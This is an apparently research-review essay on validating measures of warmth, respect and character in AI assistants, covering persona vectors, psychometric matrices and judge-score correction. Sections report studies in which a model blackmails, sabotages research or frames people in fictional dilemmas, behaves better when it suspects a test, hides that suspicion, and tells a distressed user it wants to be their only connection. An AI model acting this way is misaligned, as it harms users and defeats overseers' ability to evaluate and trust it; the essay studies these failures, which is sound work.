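| The model adopts one of two traits without naming it | A judge model detects the desired traits more often | After "loving" training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits became more alike (correlation of 0.87, up from 0.44) |
| The prompt tells the model to drop any role-play | A classifier still recognises the persona | Better on average than personas created by prompts |
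| The model continues an ordinary assistant's reply | A classifier recognises the persona in the continuation | F1 scores from 0.86 to 0.95 |
| A judge compares pairs of replies | The judge finds the trained model's reply more coherent | Won 56.5% to 94.4% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method |

The instruction to drop any role-play makes this better evidence than a single style score. Maiya and colleagues compare it to watching an actor offstage, and a persona that persists after the instruction is more than a role the model was playing. But each test measures whether the persona is recognisable or coherent. Maiya and colleagues say that their evaluations must prioritise manner over content, and their opening example shows five personas refusing to help someone buy steroids, each in its own voice. None of the four tests puts a "loving" model in a situation where honesty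 would disappoint someone.

The judge was also the model that had acted out the personas for training, so its judgements may reflect its own portrayal of "loving". Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters.

They did check for lost abilities, but they give one result too little attention. With Qwen, the persona that tells hard truths scored 47.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 54.7% for the original model. It also lost 3 points with Llama and gained less than 1 with Gemma. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions rather than courage, so the drop doesn't prove that the persona was less candid, but it does show that a model can sound like a truth-teller without becoming more accurate.

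### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. As Lambert explains it, they prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, record its activity during both sets of replies, and subtract one average from the other:

$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{shown}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{suppressed}}$

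Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The main evidence that this works is that the trait becomes more visible in the replies as the multiple grows. Researchers can also measure how far the activity points along $\mathbf{v}$ just before a reply begins, which predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait.

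This is an advance on reading transcripts because researchers can change something inside the model and see whether the score changes, much as Borsboom's causal condition requires. But what they change depends on the replies they used to build the vector. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that one number in the model's activity tracks friendly wording and another tracks concern for the user's interests. If the "warm" replies average (5, 2) and the "cold" ones (1, 2), the vector is the difference, (4, 0). Adding it will make every reply friendlier and raise the warmth score, but leave concern unchanged. To find out whether the vector carries more than wording, researchers would have to check whether replies from the model with the added vector acknowledge that the train leaves at 22:40.

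Lambert also describes work by Lu and colleagues that did examine conduct. They extracted vectors for more than 275 characters, such as "engineer" and "trickster", and found that the main difference between them was how closely each resembled the model's usual assistant persona. In long conversations with distressed users, models tended to drift away from that persona. In one conversation, a simulated user asked for it to be "just you and me forever", and the model replied that it wanted to be the user's only connection. That reply is dangerous, but a warmth score would very likely reward it for being affectionate. When Lu and colleagues limited how far the model's internal activity could drift, the model replied that isolation wasn't healthy. They measured success by a fall in harmful replies, which is much closer to a test of character than checking for a recognisable tone.

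### Good results on the test and not elsewhere

Even measuring a model's conduct isn't enough to reveal its character if the model has learned the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

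Training on test-like cases made the problem look almost solved on these dilemmas, but it didn't reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a test of actions, and a style metric is easier to satisfy than such a test.

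Other training carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on this material produced the same improvement on the dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did best overall on the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the test. A general disposition becomes a plausible explanation when training on one kind of case changes conduct in very different ones.

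A model's character may still be patchy. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". Askell and colleagues accept in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

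Similar behaviour in training can also hide differences between models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, so no one could have predicted from the shared examples alone how each model would behave elsewhere.

### When a model suspects a test

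People behave better when they think someone is watching, and a model that suspects a test may do the same. Let $p$ be the share of test cases in which it suspects one, $g$ its rate of good conduct when it does, and $u$ its rate when it doesn't. Its test result is then

$s = pg + (1 - p)u$

If $p = 0.8$, $g = 0.98$ and $u = 0.70$, the model behaves well in 92.4% of test cases. In ordinary use, where it doesn't suspect a test, it behaves well 70% of the time. The test result alone can't reveal this gap, because a model that behaved well 92.4% of the time in both settings would get the same score.

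Researchers used to be able to look in a model's written reasoning for suspicion that it was being tested, but a model needn't write that suspicion down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe Claude's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more necessary to check internal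 activity.

A model that behaves well when it suspects a test isn't necessarily pretending. A considerate model would presumably behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test, so $g$ and $u$ would be equal. But a test can't show that they are equal if the model nearly always recognises it as a test. Style scores are unlikely to help, because politeness is so easy for a model that it may well be polite in both situations even when its conduct differs.

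### What if there is nothing behind the conduct?

The argument so far may seem to assume a true self hidden behind a model's words. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected that picture of people in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that calling someone considerate describes how they tend to act and would act, not a private object inside them. The case is stronger for language models, which may have no feelings to conceal and no life outside the conversation. If a model is warm with grieving, rude and confused users, and stays warm when told to stop pretending, it is hard to see what further fact could make the warmth false. On this view, a model's character is its consistent style across enough situations.

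Researchers can also now observe models in many situations. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations and places the values Claude expresses on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Real users wrote these messages for their own purposes, so there should be less risk that Claude responded differently because it detected a test. A pattern that held across so many conversations would be worth knowing even if nobody found its cause inside the model.

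Much of this seems right, but Ryle's considerate person is considerate in what they do, so the argument works only if "style" includes actions. We do sometimes use the word that broadly. When we talk about a doctor's style of breaking bad news, we partly mean whether she tells the truth. Habitually admitting mistakes is part of a model's style in this broad sense, but not in the narrower sense that politeness and warmth programs measure. Two assistants could use equally warm words with every user while one of them kept sending people to the station an hour late. We can think that these two differ in character without believing in a hidden self.

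"Enough situations" is also a hard condition to meet. Ryle's dispositions include what someone would do in circumstances that never arise, and the models that Li, Wichers and colleagues trained show why this matters. Two models can behave the same way in every recorded conversation and differently in the next one. A defender of the view can accept this and say that their characters differed all along, but then character consists of more than recorded behavior, and the conversations that would reveal the difference may be ones that nobody has thought to test.

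## How can warmth and respect be measured more soundly?

Researchers can choose measures that reflect how a model treats people as well as how it talks. Several existing methods do this better than counting thanks and apologies. Most were developed for text that people wrote to one another, so researchers would need to validate them again before using them on an assistant.

### Separate ratings for separate traits

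One option is to fit a separate model to people's ratings of each trait, as Voigt and colleagues did for respect and formality. But they trained these models on the words of Oakland police officers and did not test them on assistants' replies.

Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, asked whether raters' history with the police affects what they see as respectful. They recruited 27 people in Los Angeles. Five had law enforcement experience, two had been arrested or jailed, and 20 had neither background. The raters read transcripts of traffic stops, scored the officer and the driver for respect from 1 to 5, and explained each score in writing. A rater's group predicted their scores. Age, gender and race had no significant effect, but with only 27 raters, the study could easily have missed one.

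The researchers then trained a language model to predict the score that a particular rater would give an officer. Its average error was 0.74 points for raters with police experience, 0.35 for the two who had been arrested or jailed, and 0.57 for those with neither background. The error for the two who had been arrested or jailed may be lowest only because the model learned two people's habits.

Golazizian and colleagues' written rubric is useful because it covers more than manner. An officer gets credit for explaining what is happening, checking that the driver understands, and making clear when the driver is free to leave. A rubric for assistants could similarly give credit for stating a deadline or leaving a decision to the user. The new rubric would need its own validation, since Golazizian and colleagues also worked only with traffic stops.

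### Labelling face acts

A *face act* supports or threatens somebody's face. There are eight kinds, because an utterance can support or threaten the positive or negative face of either the speaker or the hearer. In *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024) trained a program to label face acts. Two of the researchers labelled 1,850 sentences from Wikipedia talk pages, and their agreement on the 100 sentences they both labelled had a kappa of 0.69. The program learned from these labels, using up to four preceding sentences as context.

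| Face act | Example | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the speaker in debt | Thanking | 0.80 |
| Imposes on the hearer | Requesting | 0.73 |
| Supports the hearer's self-image | Seeking common ground | 0.58 |
| Threatens the hearer's self-image | Criticising | 0.56 |
| Threatens the speaker's self-image | Confessing a fault | 0.56 |
| Gives the hearer freedom | Granting permission | 0.40 |
| Supports the speaker's self-image | Self-promotion | 0.14 |
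| Asserts the speaker's freedom | Refusing a request | 0.04 |

The program is good at recognising thanks and almost useless for refusals, which are among the replies a developer most needs to check.

Even so, unlike politeness scores, the approach separates what someone does from how politely they do it. For example, one Wikipedia editor asks why a category has an unusual name, and another asks why somebody has requested a second review three days after the first one failed. Both questions impose on the reader, but only the second sounds like a reproach. With a better tagger, a developer could compare how politely two models criticise, and a model would no longer score higher just because it never criticised anybody.

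Soubki and colleagues ran the tagger and a politeness classifier on about 1.3 million sentences. The politeness scores correlated at 0.31 with thanks, −0.11 with criticism and 0.01 with impositions, so the two programs seem to measure different things. The comparison probably understates the correlations, because the classifier scored whole posts and the tagger scored single sentences.

Taggers can also use different definitions. *Keeping Up Appearances* (2020) introduced an earlier tagger, based on conversations in which people tried to persuade others to donate to charity. Its labels count a compliment as support for the hearer's face, whereas Soubki and colleagues follow Brown and Levinson and count it as an imposition. The two taggers would therefore label "Great question!" differently. Soubki and colleagues validated theirs only on Wikipedia discussions and advise against using it in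 public-facing products without further study.

### Coding empathy

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced a coding scheme called EPITOME in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Under this scheme, a reply gets a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of three ways to communicate empathy. The examples below are replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

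| Type of empathy | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Eight trained crowdworkers coded 10,143 replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.69. A program trained on the TalkLife codes for exploration was right about 87% of the time, but a program that always answered 0 would have been right about 73%.

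The scheme suits the people it was written for, but some of its rules would produce misleading scores for an assistant. A reply can earn a 2 for interpretation by describing a similar experience the writer has had, so an assistant could raise its score by falsely saying that it had anxiety attacks too. Replies that only give advice or facts get 0 on all three scales, as would the blunt warning about warfarin and ibuprofen. This is reasonable for a measure of expressed empathy, but it makes the total a poor measure of care.

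Interpretation is also hard to code. When Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts apply EPITOME, the experts' agreement on interpretation was low, with a median kappa of 0.29. Crowdworkers found strong interpretation in half of the conversations, but the experts found it in only a fifth. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding that models predicting empathy tend not to use what the person seeking support wrote. Such a model can detect sympathetic phrases but not whether they suit that person's message. Sharma and colleagues validated EPITOME on replies from human peers, not from assistants.

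### Who should judge a reply?

Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, measured what a speaker expresses separately from how it comes across. Raters read about 2,000 conversations between a company's customers and its human representatives, and noted what the representative was doing in one utterance, such as apologising or explaining. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how sympathetic the utterance seemed and how satisfied they would have been as the customer.

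| In the rated utterance, the representative... | Sympathy: with / without | Satisfaction: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| expresses sympathy | 3.48 / 3.04 | 3.82 / 3.74 |
| apologises | 3.12 / 3.07 | 3.69 / 3.75 |
| explains | 3.03 / 3.08 | 4.00 / 3.73 |

Expressing sympathy made representatives seem more sympathetic, but only explaining was associated with significantly higher satisfaction. Across all the conversations, satisfaction correlated at 0.58 with how helpful the utterance seemed and at 0.10 with how sympathetic it seemed. These results come from customer service, where people mostly want a problem fixed, and the raters were guessing how a customer would feel.

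It would be better to ask recipients, but they can miss problems too. The woman whose rent claim the council refused might rate a friendly reply highly because she doesn't know it left out the deadline. Researchers could ask her again once she knows the outcome of her appeal. Asking isn't always appropriate, and Sharma and colleagues point to the ethical risks of collecting ratings from people seeking mental health support.

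Recipients also feel less heard when a reply is attributed to AI than when a comparable one is attributed to a person, according to *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*. An assistant's users normally know they are talking to an AI, so this reaction is part of their experience. It would distort a comparison between assistants and human helpers, but it should affect two assistants with the same label about equally.

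Multi-turn behavioural tests depend less on impressions. FIGS, the ten-turn benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, uses assistants' replies, though its users are simulated and a judge model does the scoring. For some kinds of conduct, a researcher could avoid judging tone. For example, they could insert a wrong train time into an assistant's earlier reply, let the conversation continue for several turns, and then have the user ask the assistant to check the time. A simple program can detect whether the assistant gives the right one. Running the same conversation with cheerful, confused and angry users would show whether the assistant corrects itself for all three.

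### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Researchers with several imperfect methods need a way to tell whether they measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two scores can therefore agree because they share a trait or a method. To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

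In a hypothetical study, a classifier, a judge model and a panel of people each score 600 replies for warmth, respect and formality, giving nine scores per reply. The matrix below shows the correlations between these scores, using invented figures. W, R and F stand for warmth, respect and formality, and C, J and H for classifier, judge and human panel. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two methods' scores for the same trait are in bold.

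| | W–C | R–C | F–C | W–J | R–J | F–J | W–H | R–H | F–H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W–C | (.85) | | | | | | | | |
| R–C | .40 | (.80) | | | | | | | |
| F–C | −.20 | .15 | (.90) | | | | | | |
| W–J | **.62** | .30 | −.15 | (.90) | | | | | |
| R–J | .28 | **.58** | .10 | .45 | (.85) | | | | |
| F–J | −.14 | .12 | **.70** | −.20 | .18 | (.90) | | | |
| W–H | **.60** | .27 | −.12 | **.64** | .32 | −.13 | (.80) | | |
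| R–H | .26 | **.55** | .08 | .30 | **.60** | .11 | .42 | (.75) | |
| F–H | −.10 | .10 | **.66** | −.12 | .12 | **.68** | −.16 | .15 | (.85) |

Campbell and Fiske proposed four checks, and this matrix passes them all:

- The bold correlations should be clearly above zero. The lowest is 0.55.
- Each should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The classifier's respect score agrees with the panel's respect ratings (0.55) much more than with its warmth ratings (0.27).
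- Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The classifier's respect and warmth scores correlate at only 0.40.
- The traits should be related in the same way whichever methods are used. Here warmth always goes with respect to some extent, and slightly against formality.

Now suppose the researcher tries a second classifier on the same replies.

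| Correlation | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Its respect score with the panel's respect ratings | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Its respect score with the panel's warmth ratings | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Its respect score with its own warmth score | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The two figures other than the 0.38 suggest that the second classifier mostly measures warmth. A researcher who reported only the 0.38 could present it as modest evidence that the classifier measures respect. The judge and the panel agree about respect at 0.60, so the problem is probably this classifier, not the idea that respect and warmth differ.

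A matrix can falsely indicate validity if its methods share a bias, such as a tendency to reward friendly phrases. Campbell and Fiske defined validity as agreement between "maximally different methods". Another useful method would be to test whether readers can act correctly on each reply.

The sample should also include curt but useful replies and courteous evasions, or the study will have few cases in which warmth and respect differ. If all 600 replies came from courteous assistants, the scores would vary little and the correlations would shrink.

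Real matrices are often disappointing. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's traits with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty at 0.12. The classmates may have been rating little more than how much they liked each child.

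In studies involving language models, agreement between methods has varied widely. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.06 between two text-analysis programs' scores for the same psychological trait. *EviDial* (2026) compared five ways of judging whether there was enough evidence to assess each of nine symptoms of depression. Different methods' judgements of the same symptom correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.31 for one method's judgements of different symptoms. The paper cautions that these figures alone don't confirm construct validity.

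### Correcting for unreliability

Random error makes correlations look weaker than they are. To estimate what the correlation between two measures would be without it, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$r_{\text{corrected}} = \dfrac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$

In the 1934 study, the classmates' ratings had reliabilities of 0.82 for courtesy and 0.80 for honesty. The corrected correlation between them is

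$\dfrac{0.74}{\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.91$

The classmates barely distinguished courteous pupils from honest ones. The word-association test was much less reliable, with a reliability of 0.28 for courtesy. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two courtesy measures from 0.13 to about 0.27, which is still weak. Random error therefore explains only part of the disagreement between the methods.

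The first classifier's correlation with the panel on respect rises from 0.55 to 0.71. If the second classifier is as reliable as the first, the correlation between its warmth and respect scores rises from 0.78 to 0.95, so reporting both would add almost no information.

The formula works only if errors in the two measures are unrelated. If one odd phrase raises both of a classifier's scores, the corrected figure will be too high. The formula also requires a sensible estimate of reliability, which rescoring the same text with a fixed classifier can't provide. A better estimate might come from training two versions of the classifier on separate halves of the human ratings and comparing their scores.

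Marsh, Guo and colleagues offer a more rigorous version of the matrix in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026). They measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, use a statistical model to remove measurement error, and formally test whether the correlations meet each criterion. For respect, this would mean asking raters several questions instead of one. They also treat differences between methods as potentially meaningful. For instance, if users and onlookers rate the same replies differently, each group may be accurately reporting its own point of view.

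### Changing the wording or the substance

Unlike correlations, paired tests can show which part of a reply affects its score. They use the same two kinds of edit as Chen, Chen and colleagues' test of judge models. Here are four replies to the woman with the rent claim, who must appeal by Friday.

| | Gives the deadline | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Courteous** | "Thank you for asking. You can still appeal, so please send the form by Friday." | "Thank you for asking. You can still appeal, so please send the form when you can." |
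| **Plain** | "You can still appeal. Send the form by Friday." | "You can still appeal. Send the form when you can." |

Replies in the same column differ only in wording, while replies in the same row differ in substance but share nearly all their wording. Suppose two measures of respect give these replies the following invented scores out of 10.

| Reply | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous, with deadline | 8 | 8 |
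| Plain, with deadline | 7 | 4 |
| Courteous, without deadline | 4 | 7 |
| Plain, without deadline | 3 | 3 |
| **Average effect of courtesy** | **1** | **4** |
| **Average effect of the deadline** | **4** | **1** |

Measure A is the better measure of respect because it responds mainly to whether the woman gets the information she needs. It can still give wording some weight, since an insult is disrespectful whatever information comes with it. A formality measure should respond only to wording, and a warmth measure should probably respond to both wording and information. The same set of replies can therefore test measures of respect, formality and warmth.

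Changing the deadline alters only two or three words, so a judge has to notice what those words mean. A researcher should show the judge each version separately, because seeing two side by side would make the edit obvious. The researcher would also need hundreds of sets, covering different topics and kinds of reply, to be sure that the result didn't depend on one deadline.

Paired tests fail if changing the wording also changes the meaning, as happened with many of the hints in Li, Liu and colleagues' study and the retold stories that Wang checked.

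For a more careful check, a researcher could first list everything the original commits the speaker to, such as who must act, by when, and how certain the claim is. Two people who don't know the purpose of the study could then compare each rewrite with the list. Other readers could each see only one version and answer questions such as "When does she have to send the form?" If readers of the courteous version answered differently from readers of the plain one, the researcher would discard the pair. For edits that change the substance, the researcher would need to check that the versions match in length, politeness markers and formality.

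Some wording can't be changed without changing the substance. Dropping "I'm sorry, I misread the timetable", for example, removes an admission as well as an apology. A language model can suggest rewrites, but it shouldn't be the only check on them, because it may overlook its own changes.

### A procedure for validating a score

These methods work best together. A developer who wanted to measure respect in an assistant could proceed as follows.

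1. Define respect and choose its indicators before choosing a program. The indicators might be that a reply gives people what they need to decide, leaves the decision to them, and doesn't belittle them. A pilot study will probably show that the definition needs revising.
2. Sample several speech acts, including answers, corrections, refusals, advice and admissions of error. A score validated only on answers may fail on refusals.
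3. Collect ratings of warmth, respect and formality on separate scales, preferably from different raters, so that one impression doesn't influence all three. Give the raters the relevant facts, along with examples and counterexamples. Recruit people from groups that may disagree, and ask some users to rate their own conversations.
4. Fit a separate model to each scale, or write a separate prompt for a judge model. Keep some whole topics out of the fitting.
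5. Test the scores on those topics and on new groups of users and raters. Report the matrix, the paired tests, and the errors for each group and speech act. Comparisons between languages also need tests of measurement invariance.
6. Use a sample of human ratings to correct the judge's average score.
7. Repeat the validation after any training that could affect the score.

The correction in step 6 is simple. A judge scores every reply, and people rate a random sample. The average difference between the people's ratings and the judge's scores in that sample is then added to the judge's overall average:

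$\hat{\mu} = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{H}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{J}_{\text{sample}})$

Here $\bar{J}$ is the judge's average and $\bar{H}$ is the human average. In this invented example, the judge scores model A more generously than model B.

| Model | Judge, all 10,000 replies | Judge, sample of 400 | People, same sample | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
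| B | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

The correction reverses the ranking and puts B ahead by 0.3. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, each correction has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead then runs from about 0.02 to 0.58, so 400 ratings per model are barely enough to show that B is ahead. Each model needs its own sample because a judge may be biased towards one model's style. The method corrects the average, not the score of any single reply, and it can't remove a bias that the human raters share.

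The last step is necessary because of Goodhart's law, since evidence gathered before the training may no longer hold after it. The developer should collect new replies and new human ratings, and keep some tests out of training.

### Cost, and the case for cheap scores

Human ratings take time and money. Five people rating 600 replies for three traits would produce 9,000 ratings, which would take 150 hours at a minute each. Golazizian and colleagues paid their raters between $17.28 and $30 an hour. At those rates, the work would cost $2,592 to $4,500, and rating 400 replies for each new model would cost another $1,728 to $3,000. Long conversations would take more than a minute per rating, and these figures leave out recruitment, training and defining respect. The Los Angeles team's annotation effort took 18 months.

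A simple automated score may well be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether an update has changed their assistant's style. Ibrahim and colleagues used SocioT Warmth to follow a change in style during training, and a marker count can show that a new version apologises twice as often. The developer should run both versions on the same prompts and call the result "apologies per reply" rather than "respect".

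Somebody would still have to read some of the replies to find out why the number had changed. The new version might be apologising more because it makes more mistakes. An unchanged number can be misleading too. If the new version began telling people to send their forms "when you can" instead of "by Friday", the count of apologies would stay the same.
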